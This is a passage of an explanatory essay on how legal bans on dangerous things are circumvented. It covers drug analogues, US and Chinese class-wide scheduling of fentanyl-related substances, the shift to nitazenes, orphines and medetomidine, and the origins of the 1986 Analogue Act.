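# How Bans on Dangerous Means Are Circumvented: Drug Analogues, Self-Built Guns and AI Thresholds

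## Bans on things and what it means to get round one

Many laws forbid a thing as well as the harm people do with it. Drug laws prohibit making, selling and possessing certain substances, firearms laws do the same for certain weapons, and some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on anyone who develops a model above a certain size. The drafters of such a law have to define the thing, and some of the people who want it will look for a substitute that the definition doesn't cover. How often they succeed, and how much of the law's benefit they undo, depends a good deal on the kind of definition the drafters chose.

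In a recent case, European sellers openly offered products containing hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a compound that chemists make from the cannabidiol in cannabis plants. Drink and Drugs News' *Semi-synthetic cannabinoids on the rise, says EMCDDA* placed it in the market for "legal" replacements for cannabis. After governments put HHC under international control, other semi-synthetic cannabinoids, also made by modifying compounds from the plant, became widely available, according to *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026), a commentary from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA). Researchers know little about what these newer compounds do in humans, but reports suggest effects similar to those of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis.

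### Banning the means and banning the harm

A means-based ban forbids making, selling or having a thing, whether or not it harms anyone. A conduct-based rule forbids the harmful act itself, such as killing, burglary or fraud. The law professor Katyal (1997), in *Deterrence's Difficulty*, gives the example of burglar's tools. Having them does little harm, yet the law may forbid it because the tools and the burglary go together. Someone who breaks into a house with an unlisted tool has still committed burglary, but may well have escaped the ban on tools.

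Legislators ban dangerous means mainly so that the police can step in before anyone is harmed. A ban also simplifies proof, since the prosecutor has to show that the defendant had the thing but often need not show what the defendant did with it. *Policing Possession* (Dubber 2001) cites Charles Apprendi, who fired several rifle shots into the home of a black family. A New Jersey court sentenced him on three counts of possession. Some harms are also too large for any later punishment to match. Katyal points out that a person who already faces the maximum sentence has little legal reason to hold back from a further crime, so the threat of punishment adds the least deterrence where the possible harm is greatest.

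Dubber objects to these offences because they are convenient. Dubber counted at least 153 possession offences in New York law, and they accounted for one in five of the prison and jail sentences that the state's courts imposed in 1998. In Dubber's view, possession had replaced the old vagrancy laws as a charge that lets the police sweep up people they consider undesirable, many of whom have injured nobody. This objection matters for circumvention because the obvious response to people who get round a definition is to widen it, which brings more harmless possessors within reach of the police.

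### Why the definition and the danger come apart

A ban on a thing works only if police, customs staff and courts can tell whether an object falls under it. Drafters therefore define banned things by features that an inspector or a laboratory can establish, such as a molecular structure or a percentage. The danger usually comes from something else, which is often harder to prove.

American hemp law shows how little a legal test can have to do with how intoxicating a product is. Under the federal Farm Bill, a hemp product was legal if it contained no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. HHC is a different compound, so a product could contain a large amount of it and still be legal. *HHC Is Legal Hemp Under the Farm Bill, Fourth Circuit Rules* (Venini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that hemp-derived HHC products within the limit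 qualify as legal hemp. The ruling overturned the Drug Enforcement Administration's position that HHC was illegal because it was produced synthetically (Angell, 2026, *The Synthetic Cannabis Compound HHC Is Federally Legal Hemp, Federal Court Rules*). A newer federal ban, in force since 12 November, covers hemp products with cannabinoids that the cannabis plant cannot naturally produce (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). This ban also tests for something other than intoxication, so it can treat two equally strong compounds differently because of their origin.

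Careless drafting is only part of the explanation. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that a rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose, and that generalisations fit their purposes imperfectly. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is under-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out cases its purpose covers, because it lets reckless adults drive. It also stops careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, which makes it over-inclusive, meaning that it takes in cases outside its purpose.

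Schauer argues that courts can follow a rule's purpose whenever its wording fails to serve that purpose, but that to the extent they do, they have only a rule of thumb. A police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles per hour has little to decide beyond how fast the car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides what counts as safe. Enforcing bans according to their purpose would close many gaps, but it would also give officials much more power.

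Schauer also notices that correcting the two errors does not feel the same. If a restaurant bans dogs, admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception. Using the rule to turn away bears and pigs seems a larger assertion of authority, because it extends the rule to cases outside its wording. Schauer adds that this impression depends on whether one thinks it worse for officials to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it. Still, it helps explain why a court might readily excuse a harmless item on a list but hesitate to punish someone for a dangerous item missing from it.

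Bans on drugs and other manufactured things have a further problem, because people can design new versions that fall outside the ban after the law has passed. This enlarges the area of under-inclusion, whereas the errors in a driving age stay roughly the same size because nobody can reach the age early. Designers can also use the published definition as a guide to what to change. Larkin (2024), in *Twenty-First Century Illicit Drugs and Their Discontents*, describes the drug designer's aim as a compound that mimics the effects of an illegal drug with a structure that the law does not clearly prohibit. Katyal gives a smaller example from sentencing. American penalties rose with the weight of the drug, so dealers sold purer drugs, which packed more doses into the same weight.

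### Substitution and four things that resemble it

Substitution means switching from a controlled thing to an uncontrolled one that serves the same purpose, because of the control. If the maker deliberately designed the new thing to fall outside the legal definition, the substitution is a design-around. The compounds that followed HHC fit this description, since the EUDA attributes them to a continuing cycle in which producers create new substances to circumvent legal controls.

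Other responses to a ban can look similar at first. Britain banned mephedrone, a stimulant that websites had sold as a "legal high", on 16 April 2010. One website seller soon told reporters about an offer of new synthetic drugs to stock instead, according to the BBC's *What next after mephedrone ban?*. Naphyrone, also known as NRG-1, remained lawful for another fourteen weeks, until 23 July, according to dates from Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency. On these facts, this looks like a typical substitution of a lawful drug for a banned one.

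For *Analyses of second-generation 'legal highs' in the UK* (2010), Brandt and colleagues tested 24 products bought from 18 British websites in the six weeks after the mephedrone ban. Drawing on that work, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Legal highs* reports that the new generation of products was as likely to contain illegal drugs as legal ones. A seller who puts a banned drug in a packet with a new name is violating the ban, not getting round it. The remedy is enforcement, because the definition already covers the drug. The Centre found no obvious replacement for mephedrone and no wholesale move to a substitute, although a count of new brand names would have suggested otherwise.

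Some mephedrone users kept taking the drug after the ban but bought it from street dealers instead. This is displacement, in which the banned item stays the same but the place or the seller changes. Katyal calls the territorial version "geographic substitution" and cites a federal report on crack distributors who opened markets in smaller towns, partly because of police pressure in the cities. Uniform penalties across jurisdictions might reduce this kind of displacement, but redefining the drug would not.

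A switch to an older, uncontrolled product is harder to classify. Katyal suggests that the price of illegal drugs may have pushed some teenagers towards cigarettes and alcohol, which is substitution in the economist's wide sense. In the narrower sense, beer is a substitute for cannabis if the purpose is intoxication of any kind, but not if it is the particular effect of cannabis. It is probably more useful to ask whether the legislature knew about the product and chose not to ban it. It did with beer, so drinking beer instead of using cannabis does not get round the ban. The product's age matters less, since HHC came to Europe's attention as a new drug even though the scientific literature mentions it as far back as 1940.

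Technical progress can also make a definition outdated without anyone trying to avoid it. Some AI laws identify the most capable models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer whose better algorithms need less compute may fall below the threshold while trying only to reduce its electricity bill. Schauer's account allows for this too, since a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when enacted can fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined. The law then needs revising, but nobody has evaded it, and a clause that requires proof of intent to avoid the law would not apply.

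### Penalties as prices

Katyal's article, still a useful starting point for the theory, treats criminal penalties as prices. When the price of tea rises, people buy more coffee, which is a substitute, and fewer lemons, which go with tea. Similarly, a penalty on one activity can increase another, and Katyal argues that lawmakers should discount the benefit of reducing the first by the harm of increasing the second.

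The model is short enough to set out. Let b be the benefit a person gets from a thing, and let e be the expected punishment for it, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the sentence. A person moves from X to Y when

b(Y) − e(Y) > b(X) − e(X).

If Y lies outside the ban, e(Y) is zero, and the condition becomes b(X) − b(Y) < e(X). People switch when the satisfaction they lose is smaller than the punishment they expect to avoid. For example, if two people both value X at 10, but one values Y at 7 and the other values it at 2, the first will switch once the expected punishment for X exceeds 3, and the second once it exceeds 8. Heavier penalties on X therefore make people willing to accept poorer substitutes. If there were no substitute, both would give up X once the expected punishment exceeded 10.

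Katyal also subtracts from the benefit the harm that users expect to suffer, such as addiction or damage to their health. This perceived harm may be far from the actual harm. Users have little information about an untested compound, so they can switch to something worse without knowing it. Katyal expects dealers to substitute more readily than consumers, since dealers are motivated by money and have no particular attachment to the product.

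The main example is crack cocaine. After Congress introduced mandatory minimum sentences in 1986, a dealer with 375 grams of heroin faced the same range of punishment as one with 5 grams of crack. A survey of American twelfth graders found that the share who had ever used crack fell from 5.4% in 1987 to 3.3% in 1996, while the share for heroin rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. However, a national household survey showed a slight fall in heroin use as well. Katyal concedes that nobody had studied the connection statistically and offers the case only as theory. Because both drugs were banned, the case gives stronger support to the general claim that penalties redirect behaviour than to any claim about definitions.

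The price model's assumption that preferences are fixed is another weak point, and Katyal relaxes it later in the article. A ban may also change what people want. If it makes a whole kind of activity seem shameful, fewer people will look for a replacement than the model predicts.

### How much of the benefit survives

Suppose that a ban would remove 100 units of harm if everyone who gave up the controlled thing replaced it with nothing harmful. Now let a share s of that use move to a substitute, and let the substitute be r times as harmful for the same amount of use. The substitute then causes 100 × s × r units of harm, and the ban saves

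100(1 − s × r).

In an invented example with s = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the ban prevents 25 units of harm. With s = 0.8 and the same r, it adds 20. The ban breaks even when s equals 1/r, so if the substitute is 1.5 times as harmful as the original, the ban increases harm once more than two thirds of the use has moved. If the substitute is less harmful than the original, the ban reduces harm even when everyone switches. Widespread circumvention therefore doesn't prove that a ban has failed, and Katyal thinks governments could sometimes do good by steering people towards milder substitutes.

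In practice, r is the difficult number to estimate, because the substitute may be only months old and r changes each time a new substitute displaces the last. The formula also omits harm to people who never used the original. The EUDA worries, for example, that vapes and gummies containing the newer cannabinoids may attract new and possibly younger consumers. Also missing are enforcement costs and the losses to people with harmless uses for the banned thing.

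### Six ways to draw the line

The share s depends partly on how easily people can find an equivalent outside the ban's definition. Drafters have six main ways to write that definition. A list-based definition names each controlled item, which leaves makers of illicit opioids free to try the next unlisted compound. A class-wide definition covers every member of a described family, such as all compounds built on one chemical core. Under a similarity standard, a court asks whether an unlisted thing is sufficiently like a listed one. A functional definition covers things by what they do or are for, regardless of what they are made of or how they are made.

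A test of ease of conversion covers things that someone could readily turn into the dangerous article, such as an unfinished gun part. A proxy threshold is a numerical cutoff on something easy to measure, such as training compute, that stands in for a danger that is hard to measure, such as an AI model's capability. Drafters can also combine these methods, most often through an analogue clause, which extends a list or a threshold to unlisted equivalents.

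## Listing drugs one by one and by chemical family

The United States controls most drugs by naming them. Its Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sets up five lists, called schedules, and covers an unlisted drug only if a court finds it similar enough to a listed one. Schedule I, the strictest, holds drugs such as heroin that the government considers prone to abuse and without accepted medical use. People may make or possess them only for federally approved research. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain.

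### Getting a substance onto the schedules

Congress can add a drug to the list by passing a law, or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add it through an ordinary or a temporary procedure.

On the ordinary route, the DEA asks the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by the audit office of Congress, lists eight factors the evaluation must cover, including the drug's effects on the body, the history and scale of its abuse, the danger to public health and the risk of dependence. The DEA cannot schedule the drug if HHS recommends against control. If HHS recommends control, the DEA must still issue a formal rule, which the courts can review.

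The evaluation alone can take more than a year. In April and October 2019, the DEA asked HHS to evaluate 16 chemical relatives of fentanyl. HHS finished 11 in July 2020 and four in March 2021, and was still working on the last one at that point. The completed evaluations therefore took between nine and 23 months, even though scientists understand opioids unusually well.

Congress created the temporary route in 1984 to deal with imminent hazards to public safety. Under it, the DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health (Congressional Research Service, *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, 2025). The DEA can use this power only to put a drug in Schedule I. The control lasts up to two years and can be extended for a third if the ordinary procedure has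 begun.

A recent example is DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a temporary order on three opioids: mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15 and MGM-16. All three are chemically related to 7-hydroxymitragynine, a psychoactive compound in the plant kratom. Researchers had developed them in laboratories, but according to the DEA, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl and MGM-15 had since become common in shops as powders, tablets and liquid shots.

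The DEA notified HHS of its plan on 15 December 2025. HHS replied on 20 January 2026 that it had no objection and knew of no approved medicine containing these compounds, nor any active application to test one. The DEA dated its three-factor analysis May 2026, published a notice of intent on 6 July and brought the order into force on 26 August, for two years. Control took effect 254 days after the first letter. HHS accounted for only 36 of those days, and the longest stretch, 167 days, fell between its reply and the public notice.

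This count leaves out the time before the first letter, which may be longer. The three factors mostly concern abuse that is already happening, so the DEA usually has to wait until people are taking a drug before it can build a case. The public notice also gave sellers 51 days to clear their stock or look for a replacement.

The DEA's order covers the three compounds and their salts, esters, ethers and isomers, whichever numbering system a chemist uses to name them. A seller therefore can't escape it through a trivial variation or a change of name. But it covers only those three drugs and their close forms, and the DEA would have to start the process again for a fourth.

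American states keep their own lists and face the same problem. Louisiana's health department was still listing opioids by name in December 2026, when it added six through an emergency rule, according to KEDM's *LDH adds six synthetic opioids to Schedule I controlled substances list* (2026).

### How one rule covers thousands of compounds

A class-wide definition works as a template. The drafters specify a chemical core, the places on it where members of the family may differ, and the kinds of difference the definition covers. A chemist can then compare a compound's structure with the template and say whether the law covers it, even if nobody has seen the compound before.

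The number of structures a template covers grows quickly because the permitted variations combine. Suppose an invented template has five places that can vary, and each can stay as it is or take one of four alternatives. The template then covers 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 structures, and a sixth such place would raise the total to 15,625. A legislature that listed these compounds individually would need thousands of entries, almost all for substances that nobody has ever made.

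In 2018 the DEA applied this method to relatives of fentanyl. It had been listing them one at a time while traffickers introduced new ones, which officials compared to whack-a-mole. An order published on 6 February put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I for two years (Federal Register, 2018). According to GAO, the definition covers any unscheduled substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five types of structural change. Fentanyl itself was already scheduled, so it stayed in Schedule II. The DEA modelled the definition on one Britain had used since 1986.

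The DEA continued to publish names, but now did so to inform chemists, police and courts of what the law already covered. DEA's *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019) identified five members of the family. All five had been illegal since the original order, whereas under a conventional list each would have been legal until it was named.

The definition refers only to structure. DEA officials told GAO that adding a criterion based on a drug's effects would have left the status of each new compound uncertain until someone had studied it. HHS officials saw an advantage in such a criterion, because the government would have less need to remove harmless compounds from control later. Congress had already combined the two approaches in 2012, when it banned synthetic cannabinoids that belonged to one of five structural classes and also acted on the cannabinoid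 receptor. The DEA's choice made the 2018 rule easier to apply but also more likely to cover substances that have no effect.

It also made the rule hard to keep by the usual procedure. To make the temporary order permanent, the DEA needed HHS to evaluate the whole family on all eight factors, and HHS doubted that it could do this for thousands of substances, most of them unstudied. Congress extended the order ten times. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, made the control permanent. It adopted the DEA's definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The Act lets the government publish a list of known members, but leaving a compound off the list does not make it legal.

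China has used class-wide definitions more widely. It controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class from 1 May 2019, after American officials had pressed for it. American officials told GAO that the Chinese definition is slightly broader than the American one, although it contains four structural relationships rather than five. A definition's breadth depends more on how much variation each relationship allows than on how many it contains. China later did the same for synthetic cannabinoids and, in July 2025, for nitazenes, a separate family of synthetic opioids. A class-wide ban on a third opioid family, the orphines, took effect on 1 October 2026. Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026) reports that the rules prohibit anyone from producing, trading, transporting, using or storing these substances.

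### What happened to fentanyl analogues

The class-wide order was meant to remove the incentive to invent new versions of fentanyl, and the best-known figures suggest that it succeeded. In 2016 and 2017, American forensic laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl analogues not scheduled by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89%. GAO calculated these totals from DEA data but did not try to establish the cause of the fall.

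Most of the apparent drop in reports probably comes from moving drugs between categories. Shortly before the class-wide order, the DEA had scheduled 11 fentanyl analogues individually. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019, but GAO left these reports out of the later total because the drugs now had their own entries. The earlier total probably includes the same 11 drugs. If so, the like-for-like fall was from 7,058 to 5,852, or 17%.

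Even so, the figure of 787 means that analogues without their own entry were uncommon in the two years after the order, when traffickers might otherwise have replaced the 11 newly listed drugs with others. DEA officials credited the class-wide order, the individual listings and China's controls together. Two years of data on each side of the order, with no comparison group, are not enough to separate their effects.

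Later evidence is limited but consistent with this. Federal courts sentenced 126 people for trafficking fentanyl analogues in the 2019 financial year and 348 in 2024, according to figures the Congressional Research Service collected. Over the same period, the number sentenced for trafficking fentanyl itself rose faster, from 895 to 3,639, so the analogues' share of the combined total fell from about 12% to 9%. These figures are a rough guide because they mix individually listed analogues with those that only the class-wide rule covers, and because sentences come well after the crimes.

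Prosecutors had brought only eight cases directly under the new rule by December 2020. The ban may have deterred people, or traffickers may have found something better to sell. Data from 2018 give some support to the second explanation, because deaths involving fentanyl rose that year while those involving its analogues fell. A trafficker who goes back to ordinary fentanyl has not got round the definition, since selling fentanyl without authorisation is also illegal, but banning the analogues does little for the public if fentanyl replaces them.

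China's 2019 ban is an even clearer case of trade moving elsewhere. American customs officers seized fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China 352 times in the 2018 financial year, but only ten times in the first ten months of 2020, while seizures of shipments from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. American officials had noted since at least 2018 that criminal organisations were importing more of the ingredients and making fentanyl in Mexico. The ban can't be the only cause of this shift, because seizures from China began to fall well before it took effect, perhaps because manufacturers saw it coming.

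Controls have since extended to the chemicals used to make the drugs. In November 2025 China restricted exports of 13 fentanyl ingredients to the United States, Mexico and Canada, and it added three more in May 2026. Xinhua also reports that Chinese police have seized 27.7 tonnes of unscheduled precursor chemicals in cases since 2025. These seizures suggest that lists of ingredients, like lists of drugs, can lag behind the market.

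### From nitazenes to orphines

A rule that covers one chemical family does not restrict the others. Many people working on drug policy think this is why the opioid market has moved from fentanyl analogues to nitazenes and then to orphines.

*Beyond Nitazenes*, a Bellingcat investigation (Moens, 2026), documents the latest change, from nitazenes to orphines. American laboratory reports of nitazenes rose steadily from 2020 to 2024, then almost halved in 2025. They fell from 761 to 188 in Ohio and from 190 to 85 in Florida. Nationwide, orphine reports rose from 17 in 2024 to 165 in 2025. By November 2026, Tennessee alone had counted 71 orphine-related deaths.

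David Zhu, a drug supply researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University who published a research letter on orphines in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, argues that the bans caused these changes. Zhu told Green (2026), in *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*, that the 2018 class-wide order created a "regulatory vacuum" for nitazenes, and that China's ban on nitazenes then led to the emergence of orphines. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, a study of coroners' cases in Victoria, Australia, describes the first link more cautiously, saying that the bans on fentanyl analogues "have been associated with" new opioids from outside the fentanyl family.

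The dates fit Zhu's account of nitazenes fairly well. American laboratories had found a nitazene as early as 1999, but the drugs returned to illicit markets in Europe and North America in 2019, according to *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops*. That was a year after the American order and the same year as China's ban on fentanyl analogues. Chemists first made nitazenes in the 1950s, which is consistent with Zhu's account because a class-wide ban can turn an old, abandoned compound into a commercial product.

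Orphines also first appeared in the United States in 2019, six years before China's class-wide ban on nitazenes, so the ban cannot have brought them to the country, although it could have made them spread. Green notes that the first American overdose deaths linked to orphines came in July 2025, the same month as the ban. Manufacturers would need time to change products and ship them, so at least part of the change probably began before the ban. Suppliers may have anticipated it or reacted to China's decision in 2024 to list ten of the most widely used nitazenes individually.

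About half of 2025 came before the ban, so annual totals can't settle the matter. Monthly figures would be much more informative, especially if they showed whether nitazenes declined before orphines grew.

Britain, Canada and the United States were also restricting nitazenes at the time of China's ban, and President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act in the same month. The wider opioid market had already been changing for two years. PsyPost's *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* reports that fentanyl deaths reached a record 76,000 in 2023, began to fall in the middle of that year and had dropped by more than a third by the end of 2024. Dealers who were short of fentanyl had a reason to try other opioids regardless of the law on nitazenes.

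By the end of 2025, the rise in laboratory reports of orphines had offset only a modest part of the fall in reports of nitazenes. Nitazene reports fell by 678 in Ohio and Florida alone, while orphine reports rose by 148 in the whole country. Moens adds that orphines account for a small fraction of American overdose deaths, and that fentanyl still accounts for far more.

However, laboratory reports are a poor measure of harm. A medical examiner in Knoxville found an orphine about ten times as potent as fentanyl in one victim's body, and a few packets of such a drug could kill many people. Tennessee's 71 deaths are a lot for a drug that laboratories nationwide reported only 165 times in 2025, even allowing for growth since then. Death counts are also imperfect, because coroners in different places test for different substances and will miss a new opioid they don't test for.

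On this evidence, China's controls probably did much to reduce the supply of nitazenes, as the experts Moens consulted also believe. The controls may also have helped orphines spread, but the evidence for this is weaker, and no one has shown how many orphine sales would have happened anyway. In the net-harm formula, the share of use that moved to orphines looks fairly small so far, but their relative harm could be large.

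The people who took these drugs often did not choose to switch. *Price of Nitazenes* cites evidence that at least some of the harm comes from people who take a nitazene unknowingly because someone has sold it as another drug or mixed it into one. This bears out Katyal's expectation that dealers would substitute more readily than consumers. It also means that a warning about the new drug may not help buyers who cannot recognise it.

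China's ban on orphines was two months old at the start of December 2026, too recent for its effects to show. The criminologist Peter Reuter told Moens that orphines were "the next one" and that there was no particular reason to expect the market to stabilise.

### Xylazine and medetomidine

Something similar happened with two veterinary sedatives that dealers add to fentanyl. Xylazine became common in the American supply around 2019, and doctors associate it with severe skin wounds. Several states responded by controlling it. Medetomidine then spread rapidly. Laboratories reported it 247 times in 2023, 2,616 in 2024 and 8,233 in 2025, according to CDC's *Medetomidine in the U.S. Illegal Fentanyl Supply Increasing Risk for Overdose* (2026), though it still made up less than 1% of all drug reports.

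In a report dated October 2024, the DEA (2025) predicted that medetomidine and a close relative would be readily accessible alternatives if the federal government scheduled xylazine. At the time it had 219 laboratory submissions of the two drugs, compared with 17,332 of xylazine. The epidemiologist Nabarun Dasgupta had also suspected that medetomidine might replace xylazine, and was studying the similarities between them when the first state legislatures considered controls. Forecasts deserve more weight than explanations made afterwards. However, the DEA's forecast was about federal scheduling, and medetomidine had been in the American supply since 2021 and was already increasing when the DEA wrote.

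In *Characterizing the Emergence of Medetomidine in Southern California Fentanyl Markets*, Koncsol, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tracked the drug's arrival in a region where few had studied it. Anonymous participants brought drug samples to a community testing programme between 2023 and 2026. The researchers tested every sample with a mass spectrometer, measured concentrations in some, and calculated the share of fentanyl samples containing medetomidine in each quarter. They suggest that medetomidine may serve as a highly potent substitute for xylazine.

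A study of this kind can date a drug's arrival and measure its strength, but it can't show that xylazine laws were responsible, because it has no comparison with a similar market where xylazine remained uncontrolled. The best test would compare states that controlled xylazine at different times. If the laws were driving the change, medetomidine should have risen sooner or faster in the states that acted first, although drugs moving across state lines would blur the difference.

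Whatever its cause, the switch to medetomidine creates problems for drug testing and regulation. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Veterinary tranquilizer overtakes xylazine in North Carolina drug supply* reports that medetomidine test strips cost about $200 per hundred, against $35 for fentanyl strips. It also quotes Dasgupta's warning that tight controls on medetomidine could be "massively disruptive to human medicine", because hospitals sedate patients with a version of the same drug. Legislators can list an abandoned research compound with little disruption to anyone else, but not a sedative in daily use, so the substitutes that are hardest to ban may be those with a legitimate market.

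### Do bans favour stronger drugs?

People often cite the shift from heroin to fentanyl and then to nitazenes and orphines as support for the "iron law of prohibition", the claim that bans push a market towards more potent drugs. The usual historical example is American alcohol Prohibition, which gave smugglers good reason to prefer spirits to beer.

The argument depends on bulk. Let c be the cost of producing a dose, k the cost of moving a gram past the police (including the risk of arrest), and p the number of doses in a gram. The seller's cost per dose is then

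c + k/p.

Stricter enforcement raises the cost of moving a gram of a drug, and a more potent drug spreads that cost over more doses. If moving a gram costs $100, the cost is $10 a dose for a drug with ten doses to the gram and $1 for a drug with a hundred. The stronger drug saves the seller $9 a dose, or $18 if enforcement doubles the cost of moving a gram. Dealers who sold purer drugs because American sentences increased with weight were responding to the same incentive.

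By the same formula, the incentive fades as potency rises. Going from a hundred doses per gram to a thousand saves only another 90 cents, and going to ten thousand saves 9 cents more. Fentanyl is already at the far end of this scale, since the DEA considers two milligrams potentially lethal and a gram contains 500 times that amount. A still stronger opioid is slightly easier to hide but harder to dilute evenly, and a dealer who dilutes it unevenly may kill customers and attract the police.

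This may help explain why the market has not simply moved to the strongest drug available. Carfentanil, a known relative of fentanyl, is about 100 times as potent, yet fentanyl remains the leading cause of overdose deaths. Nitazenes range from about the strength of morphine to a thousand times that. HHC, sold as a replacement for cannabis, doesn't fit the law well either, because its appeal was that it was legal.

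Potency can also be profitable without any new ban. The European Union's drugs agency told Moens that low production and distribution costs, high potency and limited regulation may all have encouraged orphines. Only the last depends on how legislators drew the definition. Fentanyl deaths also fell after mid-2023. If the researchers who attribute the fall to a shortage of supply are right, it is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the law, which would predict that a tighter supply makes the market deadlier.

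The iron law is therefore better understood as a tendency, strongest where a weak drug is bulky and a strong one is available. It gives little help in choosing between a list and a class-wide definition because it is an argument against prohibition in general. Sellers have the same reason to reduce a drug's bulk whether the drug was banned recently or decades ago.

### Harmless compounds, medicines and research

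The main objection to class-wide definitions is that they ban substances nobody has tested. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the fentanyl definition may include inactive compounds and may also leave out dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or that differ from it in ways the definition does not mention.

No one knows how many harmless compounds the class contains. By March 2021 HHS had evaluated 15 of its members and found that all 15 were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. But forensic laboratories had found these drugs in the illicit supply, where inactive compounds would not sell for long, so the results are weak evidence about the thousands of compounds that no trafficker has chosen.

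A drug's structure can also be a misleading guide to its risks and medical uses. In 1985 the DEA temporarily controlled two fentanyl analogues because they resembled controlled drugs, but it lifted the controls the next year after finding no evidence of abuse potential. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to heroin. The DEA had scheduled by name 31 fentanyl analogues that would otherwise have met the 2018 definition, and five of them were in Schedule II because they had medical uses. One of the five, remifentanil, is a painkiller used in surgery. A similar drug discovered today would begin in Schedule I.

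The same applies to nitazenes, despite their record. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* reports a new member of that family as a possible treatment for pain and opioid addiction. A class-wide ban makes such work slower and more expensive but does not stop it.

The size of the delay is disputed. GAO found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances after the 2018 order, with a median review time of about two months. But researchers also need permission from their state and institution, and some told GAO that the whole process for a Schedule I drug can take more than a year. The approval rate also doesn't show how many people never applied. DEA officials, however, pointed out that a single research plan could cover the whole family, so researchers wouldn't have to submit a new request for each compound.

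The HALT Fentanyl Act dealt with several of these complaints. Researchers with certain federal funding, or with permission to test a new medicine, can now use a shorter procedure. Those who already have a suitable registration may start within 30 days of notifying the DEA, and the agency has 45 days to act on applications from the others. Scientists who are already studying a compound when the government bans it can continue if they apply for registration within 90 days.

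The HALT Fentanyl Act has no fast way to remove a harmless compound from Schedule I, though several other bills did. In 2019 a group of federal agencies supported the class-wide approach but recommended faster removal for harmless members of the class. HHS would have considered four factors instead of eight, and the DEA would have had to act within 90 days on a substance with no abuse potential and within 180 days on one with low potential. Under the Act, a harmless compound must go through the ordinary procedure or wait for an act of Congress. This seems a serious omission, because a class-wide rule bans compounds before the evidence on each one is gathered, and that is much easier to defend if the evidence can then change the result.

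Defendants are most exposed to this gap, because under the class-wide rule a prosecutor has to show that a substance fits the structural description, but not that it has any effect. Civil rights groups told GAO that courts could convict people over harmless substances and impose mandatory minimum sentences for trace amounts. The HALT Fentanyl Act confirmed that those minimums apply to the class. For prosecutors, one of the rule's main attractions was that they no longer had to argue about effects, which had required several expert witnesses to persuade each jury that an unlisted drug resembled fentanyl.

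## The American law on drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones

Before the class-wide order of 2018, prosecutors had to rely on the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Analogue Act) in cases involving unlisted relatives of fentanyl. The Act treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a listed one and the seller intends people to take it. Prosecutors still need the Act for new drugs outside any banned class. Lawyers have argued since the 1980s about how similar the drugs must be.

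### The designer drugs of the early 1980s

In 1982 a 42-year-old heroin user came to a clinic in San Jose, California, so rigid that he could hardly move. The neurologist found symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease, which rarely strikes before the age of fifty. *Flashback to the Federal Analog Act of 1986* (Kau, 2008) traces the case to two legal professionals who were making a synthetic opioid called MPPP in the basement of their law office. They had the right recipe but got the temperature and acidity wrong, which contaminated the drug with a poison that damages the brain. Making MPPP was legal, so prosecutors could not charge them under federal drug law.

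Accounts differ on how many people the bad batches harmed. Stackhouse's 2012 law review article, *Regulators in Wackyland*, mentions several people who developed irreversible symptoms. Brisson's *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs* (2020) puts the number of Californian victims in the hundreds, which probably includes people with milder injuries. The poisoning was accidental, and a careless maker of a banned drug could have made the same mistake, but the police could at least have arrested that maker beforehand.

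Other chemists were selling relatives of fentanyl to heroin users who did not know what they were buying. A senior DEA official testified to the Senate that some of these drugs were 100 to 500 times as potent as morphine (Rannazzisi, 2013, *Statement of Joseph T. Rannazzisi*). The DEA listed several of them in 1981 and more in 1985. According to Stackhouse, the chemists then altered the molecule again, risking only minor penalties for breaking medicine licensing rules.

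Congress responded by banning drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones. Kau reports that one senator suggested asking whether a drug "looks and quacks like a duck". The Senate said it was targeting people who set out to make or sell close copies of the most dangerous drugs, and the committee reports describe underground chemists who slightly alter listed molecules.

That picture was only partly accurate. Kau points out that virtually all "designer drugs" began as products of legitimate pharmaceutical research, and that clandestine chemists mostly copied what they found in the literature. The German company Merck discovered MDMA, or ecstasy, in 1912. Dealers took it up in the early 1980s because it resembled a listed drug called MDA but was not yet listed itself. For police purposes, choosing an old compound because it is legal is the same kind of design-around as altering a listed molecule,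 but a court later relied on the difference between the two.

### What makes a drug an analogue

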